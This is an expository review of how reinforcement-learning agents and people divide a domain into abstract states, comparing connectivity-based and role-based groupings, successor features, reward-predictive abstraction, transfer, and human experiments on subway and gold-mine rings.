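Grouping the states by connectivity gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and grouping them by role gives {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4}. Both groupings reduce six states to two, so an agent that measures simplicity by the number of abstract states has no reason to prefer either.

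Roles also depend on what one chooses to preserve. *Axiomatic Ranking of Network Role Similarity* (2011) lists four definitions, from strict to loose. The strictest requires two nodes to have the same neighbours. If one ignores any link between the two nodes, this groups 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and leaves 3 and 4 on their own. The next two definitions, one based on symmetry and the other on equitable partitions, both separate the corners from the door states here. The loosest requires only that two nodes have the same kinds of neighbour, regardless of how many. Every state in the two rooms has a neighbour, so putting all the states in one group satisfies this definition. A single group also satisfies model reduction, or bisimulation, if there is no reward to preserve.

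### What each grouping keeps

Amjad, Blöchl and Geiger (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation*, study the same choice for processes whose states change at random, with no agent acting. They distinguish two aims. The first is predictability, meaning that the current group should give as much information as possible about the next one. This suits a process that moves quickly within regions and slowly between them. The second is that the groups should themselves form a Markov process, so that knowing the exact state within a group does not improve a prediction of the next group. This suits a process whose states fall into sets with similar behaviour, and is closely related to bisimulation.

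Applied to a random walk through the two rooms, these measures give:

| Measure | Rooms | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract states | 2 | 2 |
| Bits to name the group, if all six states are equally common | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Map equation, bits per step | 2.32 | 3.62 |
| Bits the current group reveals about the next group | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Further bits the exact state would reveal | 0.20 | 0 |

The walker rarely changes rooms, so its current room is a good guide to its next one. But the chance of leaving depends on the state within the room. A walker in state 3 leaves a third of the time and a walker in state 1 never does, so a prediction based only on the room must average over them. Knowing the walker's current role barely helps predict its next role, because the walker moves so freely between corners and door states. But the current role does give the exact probability of each next role, since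 the chance of moving to a door state is one half from any corner and one third from any door state.

Under the map equation, roles are clearly worse than no groups, at 3.62 bits per step compared with 2.56. Naming the group takes slightly fewer bits with roles than with rooms, but only because the two role groups differ in size. Rooms and roles therefore tie on one of the three measures of simplicity, rooms do better on another, and roles do slightly better on the third.

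Each of the two aims fails in some cases if pursued alone. Putting every state in one group makes the exact state useless for predicting the next group, so a method that cares only about this has a trivial solution. And if each state in a sequence is independent of the last, there is nothing to predict, so every grouping is equally good by the measure of predictability. Amjad and colleagues therefore combine the two in a single cost:

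$$(1-2w)\,C_{\text{exact}} + w\,C_{\text{pred}}$$

*C*_exact is the last row of the table, and *C*_pred is the predictive information that the grouping loses. An exact state gives 1.31 bits of information about the next one, so grouping by room loses 0.90 bits and grouping by role loses 1.29. Roles have the lower cost of these two groupings if *w* is below about 0.25, and rooms do if it is higher, but the domain doesn't determine *w*.

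In a test on the sequence of characters in *The Great Gatsby*, several settings put most of the lower-case vowels in a group of their own. With *w* at zero, the groups made little sense. The vowels also show that a group can help with prediction even if its members are not especially likely to follow one another. Vowels and consonants tend to alternate, so knowing that a letter is a vowel helps to predict the next letter.

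### Two patterns in one table

The successor representation contains both groupings of the six states. One of its eigenvectors separates the rooms by sign, and the next, (1, 1, −1.33, −1.33, 1, 1), gives every corner one value and both door states another. This is expected because, as Scholkemper and Schaub point out, a network has all the eigenvalues of the smaller network formed by its exact roles. The same holds for the random walk here. When the states are grouped into corners and door states, the walk between the groups has eigenvalues 1 and −1/6, and the eigenvector that separates the groups has eigenvalue −1/6.

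Connectivity methods find the rooms first because the pattern of rooms changes more slowly along a walk than the pattern of roles. A method that looked for eigenvectors with equal values at equivalent states would skip the rooms and keep the roles. The two methods could use the same data and differ only in which part they discard.

Each grouping discards what the other keeps. An agent that knows only roles can't tell whether the domain has rooms at all. In this two-by-three grid, the corners and the middle states have exactly the same numbers of neighbours of each kind as in the two rooms:

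```
1---3---5
|   |   |
2---4---6
```

Every corner is next to one other corner and one middle state, and every middle state is next to two corners and the other middle state. The role grouping is again {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4}, but the grid has no doorway, and removing the link between 3 and 4 would leave the grid connected.

### Adding a reward

A reward can remove most of the roles without changing the rooms. Suppose that entering state 6 of the two-room domain earns a reward and ends the attempt. The connections stay the same, so a method that uses only connections still finds the two rooms. But the agent can exactly merge only states 1 and 2, as in the earlier example with a reward at state 5. Relabelling its actions doesn't help, because states 4 and 5 are each one move from the reward but only state 4 has a move to state 3.

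Grouping states by role still works if the reward changes so that the agent earns a point whenever it passes through the door, in either direction. Corners remain equivalent to each other, as do door states. Two abstract states are enough for the best policy, which is to go from a corner to the nearest door state and then keep crossing. Knowing only the room would not be enough, since the agent must act differently in states 1 and 3. If the agent instead earns a point for every step it spends in the left room, it needs to know which room it is in, and it can't work that out from its role.

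Exact roles are also fragile. Attaching a seventh state to state 1 barely affects the rooms, because the door is still the only link between them. But it breaks the symmetry, so the coarsest equitable partition now has six groups for seven states, with only 5 and 6 still together. Scholkemper and Schaub note that in almost all random graphs, every node ends up in its own group. They therefore fix the number of roles in advance and look for the grouping closest to equitable. This makes roles usable in irregular networks, but someone also has to choose the number of roles.

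### Whether a better language would settle it

A defender of simplicity could answer that these conflicts come from crude measures of simplicity. Counting abstract states ignores most of what a representation contains, and the map equation allows only one kind of code. The shortest description might identify a single best grouping if the language for describing domains were rich enough.

Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, provide the best evidence for this view. They show that any method that divides a network by maximising a score implicitly assumes a probability model of networks and their groups. From that model, one can calculate how many bits it takes to describe a network together with its division, and so compare very different methods on one scale. Two popular methods, the map equation and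 modularity, turn out to assume groups of the same size and density. (Modularity compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance.)

In a comparison of several methods on 509 real networks, the nested stochastic block model gave the shortest description for the vast majority. This model allows any pattern of links between groups and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. Where a more specialised method did better, the difference was small. Flexibility adds little to the description length because any language that combines *M* simpler languages needs at most log₂ *M* extra bits to indicate which one is in use, if all are equally likely. For eight languages, that is 3 bits, regardless of the size of the network.

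This appears to conflict with a "no free lunch" theorem. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* takes the theorem to mean that any method that does better on some inputs must do worse on others. Peixoto (2021), in *No free lunch in community detection?*, replies that the theorem's scenario is incompatible with Occam's razor. The theorem averages over all pairings of a network with a division, and in nearly all of these the division is unrelated to the links. Such cases can't be compressed, so they have little bearing on domains that have structure to find. The reply succeeds on this point, and some languages are better than others for describing real networks.

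It is less successful at settling the choice between rooms and roles. Scholkemper and Schaub generate test networks that contain two communities, each with the same three roles. The standard block model should find six groups, one for each combination of community and role. In the two-room domain, the corresponding groups are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. This grouping keeps both the room and the role, but when all six states are equally common it takes 1.92 bits, compared with 2.58 for the exact state. An agent with only 1 bit of memory still has to give up either the room or the role, and a more expressive language doesn't determine which.

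The language also affects how large one grouping's advantage is. Suppose the sender describes the links of the two-room domain to a receiver who already knows the groups and the number of links within and between them. If the groups are rooms, nine graphs fit these numbers, so the sender needs another 3.2 bits to identify the right one. If the groups are roles, 1,050 graphs fit, and the sender needs 10.0 bits. If the language can instead state how many neighbours of each kind a corner or a door state has, only 18 graphs fit the roles, and the sender needs 4.2 bits. The rooms still require fewer bits, but the difference is 1 bit instead of nearly 7.

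The best grouping also depends on what is being described. Rosvall and colleagues built two networks of 16 nodes that differ only in the direction of some links. Modularity divides both into the same four groups. The map equation finds those groups in one network but a single group in the other, where no path is longer than one link. They conclude that modularity may be better for studying how a network formed, and the map equation for studying movement through it. Peixoto and Kirkley would compare the two methods by how well they compress the network, which is a fair test of a model of the network. An agent may care more about compressing its own movements, its solutions to tasks or the values of its actions, and each of these can have a different shortest description.

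Peixoto and Kirkley acknowledge that a good simplification of a network is "intrinsically tied to an ultimate objective". For example, an agent might earn points for crossing the door. Dividing its domain into rooms gives the shorter description in both of the languages above, but an agent that kept track only of which room it was in would not know when it was at the door.

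## What carries over to new rewards, tasks and larger problems

An agent usually forms its abstractions in one setting and needs them in another, where the reward may have moved, the task may have a different layout, or a familiar task may be much larger. Whether an abstraction is still useful there depends on what it preserves.

### New rewards in the same domain

Groups of states based only on how the states connect remain valid when the reward changes, but the agent still has to work out how to behave. More carries over with successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, because they store predictions about behaviour.

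They extend the successor representation from individual states to any features that matter for reward. Let **f**(*s*) list the features of state *s*. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, define the successor features of a policy π as

$$\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathbf f(s_1) + \gamma\,\mathbf f(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\mathbf f(s_3) + \dots \mid s_1 = s,\ a_1 = a\big]$$

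This is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π. If the reward in each state is a weighted sum of its features, **f**(*s*) · **w**, the value of the action is a single dot product:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf w$$

A new reward changes only the weights **w**, so the agent can evaluate an old policy on it without trying the policy out.

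Suppose the agent in the two-room domain may stay where it is, and earns its reward for each step it spends in certain states. It keeps track of two features, being in state 2 and being in state 5. From earlier tasks, it has one policy for going to state 2 and staying there, and another for doing the same in state 5. A new task pays 1 per step in state 2 and 2 per step in state 5. With γ = 0.9, an agent in state 3 can work out these values for two of its moves:

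| First move | Policy afterwards | Successor features | Value with **w** = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To state 2 | Go to 2 | (9, 0) | 9.0 |
| To state 2 | Go to 5 | (0.9, 6.56) | 14.0 |
| To state 4 | Go to 2 | (7.29, 0) | 7.3 |
| To state 4 | Go to 5 | (0, 8.1) | 16.2 |

Generalised policy improvement, the rule behind the option keyboard, takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

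$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\, \max_i\; \boldsymbol\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf w$$

In this example the agent moves to state 4, since its other moves are worth less than 16.2. The resulting policy never does worse than any stored policy, and it can do better than all of them. If states 2 and 5 both carry a penalty of 1 instead, the rule takes the agent from state 3 to state 1 and keeps it there, so it never receives a penalty. Both old policies would end up receiving one at every step.

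The rule doesn't work for a reward that the features leave out. If the new task gives a reward only in state 6, no weights on the two features can express that. Adding a feature for state 6 solves only part of the problem, because neither old policy ever goes there. An agent in state 4 or 5 would step into state 6 and stay, since it can reach the reward in one move. But in the left room, every move has a predicted value of zero, so the agent has no reason to go through the door.

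Universal successor feature approximators, a later extension, make the predictions depend on the reward weights, so one network covers a family of policies. As Lehnert and colleagues point out, the extension still assumes that the transitions stay the same. If a door closes, for example, every prediction about a route through it is wrong.

### New tasks with the same abstract form

A driver who has learned to change gear with the right hand can soon do it with the left in a car with the steering wheel on the other side, because the order of the gears and the use of the clutch are the same. Lehnert and colleagues asked which kind of state abstraction allows this sort of reuse.

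They compare two kinds. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps enough information for the agent to earn as much reward as possible. A reward-predictive abstraction φ keeps enough to predict the rewards that would follow any sequence of actions, including bad ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid \phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t\big]$$

In one example, an agent on a three-by-three grid earns a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand column. Moving right is always the best action, so the agent can maximise reward with an abstraction that merges all nine squares into one state. To predict rewards, it must know its column, which takes three abstract states. Now suppose the reward moves to a different column and a barrier blocks part of the grid. An agent with the three column states can still learn the new task, but an agent with a single state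 can't tell whether to go left or right.

Only the grouping of equivalent states carries over. The agent has to relearn how the groups are connected and where the reward is. Even the grouping can become invalid when the reward moves. In the two-room domain, states 1 and 2 are equivalent while the reward is at state 5 or 6, but not if it moves to state 2.

To compare the two kinds without depending on a particular learning algorithm, Lehnert and colleagues tried all 21,147 ways of dividing nine states into groups. They used three sets of tasks: grids with columns, 100 random MDPs, and grids with different walls and goals. In each set, they scored every grouping on one randomly chosen task, first by the reward an agent earned with it and then by how accurately it predicted rewards during random ten-step walks. They then tested the best 5 per cent by each score on the other tasks in the set.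 In all three sets, the groupings that had predicted rewards best in the first task earned more in the others, on average, than the groupings that had earned the most in the first task.

The first two sets favour this result, because every task in a set had the same three groups built into it. The grids with walls are a harder test, since merging squares there always loses some useful information. The reward-predictive groupings still did better in these grids. When both kinds of grouping had to use exactly three groups, that lead shrank and neither kind allowed optimal behaviour, though some groupings with six or seven groups allowed nearly optimal behaviour. The researchers add that groups of neighbouring squares roughly preserve an agent's location, so such groups should work fairly well in any of these grids. Grouping by connections can therefore be a reasonable substitute when the agent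 doesn't know what future tasks will reward.

In a second experiment, an agent faced 20 tasks in a row and built a collection of abstractions. Each task had nine states that could be grouped into three. About three-quarters of the tasks shared one grouping, and the rest shared another. The effects of the actions and the rewarded transition changed from task to task. For each task, the agent weighed the abstractions in its collection against a new one, favouring those that suited the task and those it had used often.

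Over 100 such sequences, an agent that judged abstractions by reward prediction kept only the two correct ones. An agent that judged them by reward could also behave optimally, but it needed four or five abstractions at best. Both agents had complete tables of each task's transitions and rewards, and the experiment did not penalize them for building new abstractions.

In a third experiment, the agents learned by trial and error in five maze tasks with 200 states each. The tasks used two mazes that were mirror images and required different routes. Half of the information in the states was irrelevant. In three tasks, each square could be light or dark, and in the other two, each square in the right half could be red, green or blue. The shade or colour changed at random and had no effect on the route. The agent received only a number for each state, so it had to discover which numbers stood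 for the same square.

The reward-predictive agent learned the first two tasks no faster than ordinary Q-learning, because it had no abstraction to reuse yet. It learned the other three faster, reusing the light-and-dark grouping from the first task in the third and fourth tasks, and the colour grouping from the second task in the fifth. The reward-maximising agent reused an abstraction only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

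### Predicting events instead of rewards

A state's future rewards change when a task changes what each event is worth. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in April 2026 but reports research from 2018 to 2021, therefore describes states by the events themselves. It defines an outcome as an event that may matter for reward, such as stepping on a green tile, and each task gives every outcome a weight. A green tile might be worth 10 points in two grids, while a red one is worth -10 in the first and -1 in the second.

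An outcome-predictive representation lists the outcomes that an agent can expect after every possible sequence of actions of a given length. Unlike successor features, this list doesn't depend on a policy. An agent can also use it to compare states from different tasks, since two states are equivalent if their lists match. Across 660 small grids, 2,544 states reduced to the 370 abstract states mentioned earlier. But the lists are long, since four possible moves give 5,460 sequences of up to six steps.

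An agent with a policy for the abstract states of one task can reuse it in another task wherever the two tasks share abstract states. Treating more states as equivalent can increase this overlap, but it also makes the agent act the same way in states that may need different actions. Except in trivial cases, no abstraction gives both the widest overlap and the best possible behaviour.

The paper's solution is to use coarse abstractions inside skills. Two mazes may share no equivalent states if the agent predicts outcomes all the way to the goal, yet both may contain the same corridor. A skill for walking along the corridor needs to predict only the next few steps, and over that distance the states in the two corridors match. In the paper's tests, these skills considerably sped up learning in new tasks, but the agents received perfect predictions and didn't have to learn them.

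### When reuse does harm

Negative transfer occurs when an agent that reuses earlier learning does worse than one that starts from scratch. Lehnert and colleagues found it in their sequence of maze tasks. An agent that began each task with the successor features from the previous one took more steps to reach the goal over the sequence than an agent that reset them every time. The old features predicted paths through a maze with different walls, so the agent had to correct them before it could learn the new route.

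Reusing successor features did help in the fourth task, which had the same light and dark squares as the third but a different maze. Successor features therefore seem to contain some information about which states are equivalent, mixed with information about routes.

Reusing equivalences also worked better than reusing predictions in a simulated guitar task, where agents had to learn the scale C-D-E-F-G-A-B and then A-B-C-D-E-F-G. A guitarist can play the same note at several places on the fretboard. The reward-predictive agent learned these equivalences from the first scale and played the second correctly after ten episodes. By then, an agent that reused its successor features hadn't learned the second scale, even though both scales contain the run from C to G.

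Even states with identical predictions may require different behaviour. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two tasks. In both, the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or make another move first. Any fixed second action after that move earns 1 on average, so the starting states have the same expected outcomes. In the first task, both choices are equally good, and the agent may choose the immediate reward.

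In the second task, the other move leads at random to one of two states that the agent can tell apart, and the right action in each always earns 2. An agent that copies its old policy still earns only 1. The paper calls this a carefully constructed case. It also proves that copying is safe if a fixed plan always does as well as reacting to events, as in deterministic domains, and if both tasks give the outcomes the same weights.

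An agent can limit the damage from an unsuitable abstraction by continuing to learn about the full problem. The reward-predictive agent in the maze tasks ran a separate Q-learner for each abstraction in its collection and another for all 200 states. It mixed their choices according to how well each abstraction seemed to suit the current task, so an unsuitable one had little influence. This requires a separate table of values for every abstraction.

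### The same task on a larger scale

A child who can play "hot and cold" in a bedroom can also play it in a park. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) turn this game into a learning problem on an infinite grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right. After each move, it observes only whether it got closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"), not its position.

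The agent's state is therefore its whole history of moves and observations, of which there are infinitely many. To reach the goal in close to the shortest time, however, the agent only has to work out which of eight directions to follow, and it can do that anywhere on the grid from its recent moves and the feedback on them. It starts at most three steps from the goal in training, but in tests it may start 50 steps away and then pass through positions it has never visited.

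To analyse when such an abstraction is good enough, Mustakim and Lehnert define a successor-weighted model reduction. Ordinary model reduction requires merged states to match exactly, and approximate versions usually limit the largest mismatch. The new definition limits the average mismatch, weighted by how often the agent takes each action in each state:

$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big|R(s,a) - R_\phi(\phi(s),a)\big| \le \varepsilon_r$$

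$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\sum_{C}\big|T(C\mid s,a) - T_\phi(C\mid\phi(s),a)\big| \le \varepsilon_p$$

*R*_φ and *T*_φ are the rewards and transitions of the abstract model, and *T*(*C* | *s*, *a*) is the chance of landing in group *C*. The weight *d*^π is the successor representation for the agent's starting distribution, extended to cover actions and scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose an agent starts 20 steps from a reward at the left end of a corridor and always moves left. Its abstract model puts every position except the goal in one group and gives each move left a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the goal. The mismatch in transitions is 1.9 out of a possible 2 in the position next to the goal, where the true chance is 1, and 0.1 in the other positions in the group. With γ = 0.9, the average mismatch, weighted by discounted time, is only 0.11 because the agent spends so little of that time next to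 the goal. Two abstract states, the group and the goal, may then be acceptable, although a limit on the largest mismatch would rule them out. Grouping states by their action values would not merge these positions either, because the values depend on the distance to the goal.

The result depends on the policy that supplies the weights. If the agent always moved right, it would never find the reward, and merging the whole corridor into one state would satisfy the definition.

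The main theorem limits how much reward an agent loses in the test task if it uses the policy that is best in its abstract model of the training task:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\phi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\underbrace{\epsilon_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,\epsilon_p}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\delta_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,\delta_p}_{\text{estimation error}}\Big]$$

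*J* is the expected discounted reward from the test starting points, and *V*max is the highest possible value. ε*ᵣ* and ε*ₚ* are the weighted mismatches from the definition, while δ*ᵣ* and δ*ₚ* measure how much the abstract rewards and transitions differ between the training and test tasks. The theorem adds up these errors for two sets of visit frequencies in the test task, those of the optimal policy and those of the agent's own policy. An abstraction therefore has to be accurate both where the optimal policy would go and where the agent actually goes.

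This guarantee can be very weak. In the corridor with two abstract states, the best abstract policy is to keep moving left, which is optimal. But with a reward of 1 at the goal, the formula's bound on the loss is about 11, more than the highest possible value of 10.

The number of abstract states affects the two kinds of error in opposite directions. With more of them, each group can contain more similar histories, so the approximation error can fall. But the agent also has more abstract states to learn about, and the test may lead it to some that it never encountered in training. Mustakim and Lehnert estimate this risk by assuming that the visit frequencies in training and testing are independent and that all possible frequencies are equally likely. With *n* abstract states and *T* training steps, the expected share of test visits to unfamiliar abstract states is

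$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}$$

After 1,000 steps, this share is about 0.7 per cent with eight abstract states and 50 per cent with 1,000 states. As the number of states increases, the sum of the two kinds of error first falls and then rises.

They illustrated the curve in the warm–cold game with an abstraction that keeps only the agent's most recent moves and observations. Each additional step it keeps multiplies the number of possible abstract states by up to eight. They listed every short history that could occur in training and, for each, used the agent's true position to count how often each action was best. The agent then chose actions in proportion to these counts, or at random if the history was not on the list.

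When the agent started 50 steps from the goal, it made the fewest mistakes with a memory of four steps. A memory of one or two steps was often too short to determine which way to go, and with more than four, the agent increasingly met histories that were not on the list. From starting points like those in training, it made about two mistakes, roughly the number it needs to work out where it is. It made more mistakes from farther away, but not more in proportion to the distance.

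A small number of abstract states doesn't help if training leaves out something the test requires. In another example, a sign at the start tells the agent whether to go left or right along a corridor. Three abstract states are enough, one for each sign and one for the goal. An agent that has seen both signs can solve corridors of any length, whereas an agent that uses its complete history soon does no better than random as corridors get longer. But an agent that has seen only one sign can't respond correctly to the other.

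The theory combines the two guides that Ho and colleagues described, since visit frequencies depend partly on how states are connected, and having few abstract states is a form of simplicity. But the frequencies only determine how much each error counts. They don't lead the agent to group states that are close together. In the warm–cold game, two positions that require the same direction can be any distance apart.

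Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that this kind of generalisation may require limits on an agent's resources. Their theorem can't establish that, because an upper limit on the loss doesn't show that an agent with more abstract states must do badly. The experiment also used a table that treats every unlisted history as completely new, whereas a neural network might respond sensibly to a long history because it resembles a familiar one. The paper doesn't test this and leaves the design of an algorithm that learns such abstractions to future work.

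## Experiments on how people divide up a domain

An artificial agent's algorithm determines which abstractions it forms, but researchers can't inspect a person's algorithm, so they infer how people divide a domain from their behaviour. Usually they design a small graph, let people learn it one move at a time, and then ask a question whose answer depends on how people have divided it. In the early experiments, the graph's connections alone suggested one division. Later experiments removed that cue or used graphs on which different theories predict different answers.

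### Breaks in a stream of images

Schapiro and co-authors (2013) showed 30 people a sequence of images that followed a graph of 15 states, grouped into three densely connected communities of five. As Tomov and colleagues describe the experiment, people pressed a key whenever they felt a natural break in the sequence. They pressed significantly more often when the sequence moved from one community to another, though they had never seen the graph or heard that it had communities.

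Some stretches of the sequence visited every state exactly once, so the effect doesn't depend on having just seen the same images. The look of the images can't explain it either. In the brain-scanning version of the experiment, described in *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*, the researchers assigned abstract, fractal-like images to the states at random.

Brain recordings also reflect the communities. In *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries* (2024), scalp recordings for two images had an average correlation of 0.35 if the images came from the same community and 0.29 if the images lay on either side of a boundary. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) reports recordings from neurons in patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The neurons' activity came to resemble the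 graph behind a sequence of images, but it also reflected which images were likely to come next.

The participants had no goal to reach, so their groupings did not depend on tasks or rewards. But the experiments can't show whether the groupings came from the domain's connectivity or from a preference for simple representations, because a learner with a low-effort, error-prone memory would also notice the communities.

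### A bus stop for a town

Solway and colleagues asked whether people use such groupings to plan. They defined the best hierarchy as the one that gives the shortest description of the solutions to all tasks. The agent has to define each skill once, and the skill then becomes an extra choice at the start of each task and in any state next to another region.

By this measure, dividing the two-room domain into its rooms doesn't help. If every pair of states provides one task in each direction, the solutions take about 74 bits without skills and 83 bits with one skill for leaving each room. The rooms are so small that the skills save too few choices to offset the bits they add. Solway and colleagues' first experiment used a larger graph, a town of ten places in two groups of five, joined by a single road. There the solutions take 222 choices among three neighbours, or about 352 bits, without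 skills. With one skill for leaving each half, they take 130 choices among four possibilities and 32 among three, and defining the skills takes ten more choices among three. The total is then about 327 bits, so dividing the town at the road saves about 25 bits.

Forty people spent 40 to 55 minutes learning which places were next to each other. Every place had three neighbours and came up equally often, and nobody saw a map. Before making any deliveries, people chose where to put a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. They picked the two places at the ends of the connecting road 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

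The bus stop may have prompted people to look for central places, so the next two experiments left it out. In the second experiment, ten people learned a different town and sometimes had to name one place on the shortest route between two others. They tended to name the bottleneck. In the third, 21 people judged whether a given place lay on the shortest route, and their correct answers were faster when the place was at the boundary between regions.

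The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. The best hierarchy divides the puzzle's positions into three regions, one for each peg the largest disk can be on. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one that crosses a single boundary between regions and one that crosses two. Of 35 people, 17 chose the solution with one crossing more often, and 7 chose the solution with two crossings more often.

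These results fit the idea that people plan over regions first and fill in the steps later. They don't show why people chose those regions, because the shortest code divides all these graphs at their bottlenecks. Solway and colleagues think people might find the same regions just by learning to predict what comes next. They don't suggest that people calculate code lengths, which would require knowing the solutions in advance.

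### A prior over groupings

Tomov and colleagues treat grouping as a problem of inference. Their learner assumes that hidden clusters produced everything it observes, and works backwards to find them. In the assumed process:

- Each state in turn joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one, with a probability proportional to a constant α. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process.
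- Some pairs of clusters are linked by one special connection, called a bridge.
- Any other two states are connected with probability *p* if they share a cluster, and with a lower probability if they don't.
- A task is less likely to have its goal in a different cluster from its start.
- States in the same cluster give similar rewards.

If *H* is a set of clusters with its bridges and *G* is the graph, the learner's belief after seeing the tasks and rewards is

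$$P(H \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{rewards} \mid H)\; P(\text{tasks} \mid H)\; P(G \mid H)\; P(H)$$

The last two factors correspond roughly to the two guides in the 2019 review. *P*(*H*) favours a few large clusters, and *P*(*G* | *H*) favours clusters with dense connections inside and sparse ones between them.

With α = 1, the value in the paper, the rule for joining clusters gives a probability of 1/6 to putting all six states of the two-room domain in one cluster and 1/180 to dividing them into two rooms, a ratio of 30 to 1. But the connections are about 106 times as likely if there are two rooms with a bridge at the door, so the two-room hierarchy is about 3.5 times as probable overall as the single cluster.

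Now suppose the learner gets ten tasks, each going from state 1 to state 5. The model assigns low probability to tasks that cross between clusters, so these tasks are evidence against dividing the states into two rooms. After the ten tasks, the single cluster is about 1.8 times as probable as the two rooms, although the connections haven't changed.

Such tasks are penalised because of how the learner plans. It first finds a route between clusters and then works out only the steps to the next bridge. With a billion states and nine levels of clusters, it needs to consider about 19 items at a time to find its first moves, instead of a billion. However, it ignores every connection between two clusters except the bridge, so it may miss a shortcut. Planning within a cluster is always optimal, so it helps to cluster states that often occur in the same task.

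### Tasks that create groups on a ring

To test this prediction, Tomov and colleagues needed a graph whose connections favour no grouping. They used a ring of ten subway stations:

```
[ 1 --- 2 --- 3 ] --- [ 4 --- 5 --- 6 ]
  |                                 |
[ 10 ------ 9 -------- 8 ---------- 7 ]
```

The brackets show the groups that the tasks were meant to produce. In the first experiment, 87 people made 80 practice trips. A quarter of the trips went from 1 to 3, a quarter from 4 to 6 and a quarter from 10 to 7, and the rest had random starts and goals. People then had to go from 6 to 1. Both routes take five steps, but the route through 5 crosses one boundary between groups and the route through 7 crosses two. Of the 87 people, 58 set off towards 5.

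Habit can't easily explain this. The practice trips went the other way, from 4 to 6, and people had passed through stations 5 and 7 about equally often. An agent that had learned only which stations were rewarding would have gone to 7, because it was often a goal.

The second experiment removed station 10, so the route through 7 was one step shorter than the other. After practice trips that favoured the same kind of grouping, 53 of 78 people still set off on the longer route, significantly more than in a control group that made only random trips. But the control group didn't clearly prefer the shorter route either, which suggests that many people had not learned the map well.

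In two further experiments, people could therefore see the whole map at all times. On the ten-station ring, 51 of 77 people set off towards station 5. On the nine-station ring, 52 of the 119 people whose practice trips were misleading took the longer way, compared with 21 of 90 and 22 of 88 in two control groups. The misleading trips nearly doubled the rate of this mistake, even though people could have avoided it by looking at the map. The model predicted that most people in the misled group would take the longer way, but a small majority took the shorter one.

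The third experiment, with 127 people, changed partway through which grouping the tasks favoured. The first tasks favoured groups that put three boundaries on the route through 5 and two on the route through 7. In the last test of that stage, 75 people chose the route through 7. The tasks then switched, unannounced, to those of the first experiment, and the preference reversed. The model predicted much larger effects in both stages. People also moved more slowly across the supposed boundaries than along equally practised connections within a group.

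Tomov and colleagues designed the third experiment to rule out a simple association between neighbouring stations. They acknowledge that a more elaborate account might still explain all five experiments. People could plan over individual stations, without clusters, but treat a move between weakly associated stations as longer. On either account, the tasks cause the preference, since every station on the ring has the same pattern of connections.

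### Rewards that create groups

The two experiments on reward replaced the stations with gold mines. The first tested whether people generalise rewards within a cluster. Thirty-two students saw a map with one well-connected cluster. They learned that mines usually yield 15 grams a day but one mine had yielded 30 the day before, then chose which of two other mines to try. Twenty-four chose the mine in the same cluster as the rich one. The successor representation also predicts this choice.

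The second experiment used the ring of ten mines again. The mines were in three groups, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10, and all the mines in a group always paid the same amount. The amounts changed at random during the experiment, so neither side of the ring stayed richer. On the test trip from mine 6 to mine 1, 102 of 174 people took the route that crossed fewer boundaries between groups.

This is the only ring experiment in which neither the connections nor the practice trips favoured a grouping, so it provides the most direct evidence that rewards can create groups. The evidence is weaker than that from the task experiments, since 59 per cent is not far from an even split (*p* = 0.03). Every mine also displayed its amount, so people may have grouped the mines by matching numbers, and might have done so even if the numbers had not stood for rewards.

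In an eighth experiment, people seemed to explore in the way that would most reduce their uncertainty about the clusters, which suggests that they keep several possible groupings in mind.

### Subgoals and the cost of planning

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) start from the effort of planning. A person going from work to the post office might first plan a route to a familiar café on the way, because two short plans are easier to make than one long one. If every state offers three moves, a search for a six-move route has 3⁶ = 729 sequences to check, while two searches for three-move routes have only 2 × 3³ = 54 in total.

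They score a stretch of the journey, from state *s* to subgoal *z*, by subtracting both its length and the time *t* that the search takes:

$$R(s,z) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of states in the plan} + t\big]$$

With a set of subgoals *Z*, the planner chooses the best chain of stretches to the goal *g*:

$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \big\{ R(s,z) + V_Z^g(z) \big\}, \qquad V_Z^g(g) = 0$$

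The best set of subgoals has the highest value averaged over all the tasks, so it depends on the connections, the tasks and how the agent searches. For instance, a subgoal halfway along a route helps an agent that searches systematically but slows one that wanders at random, because that agent might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

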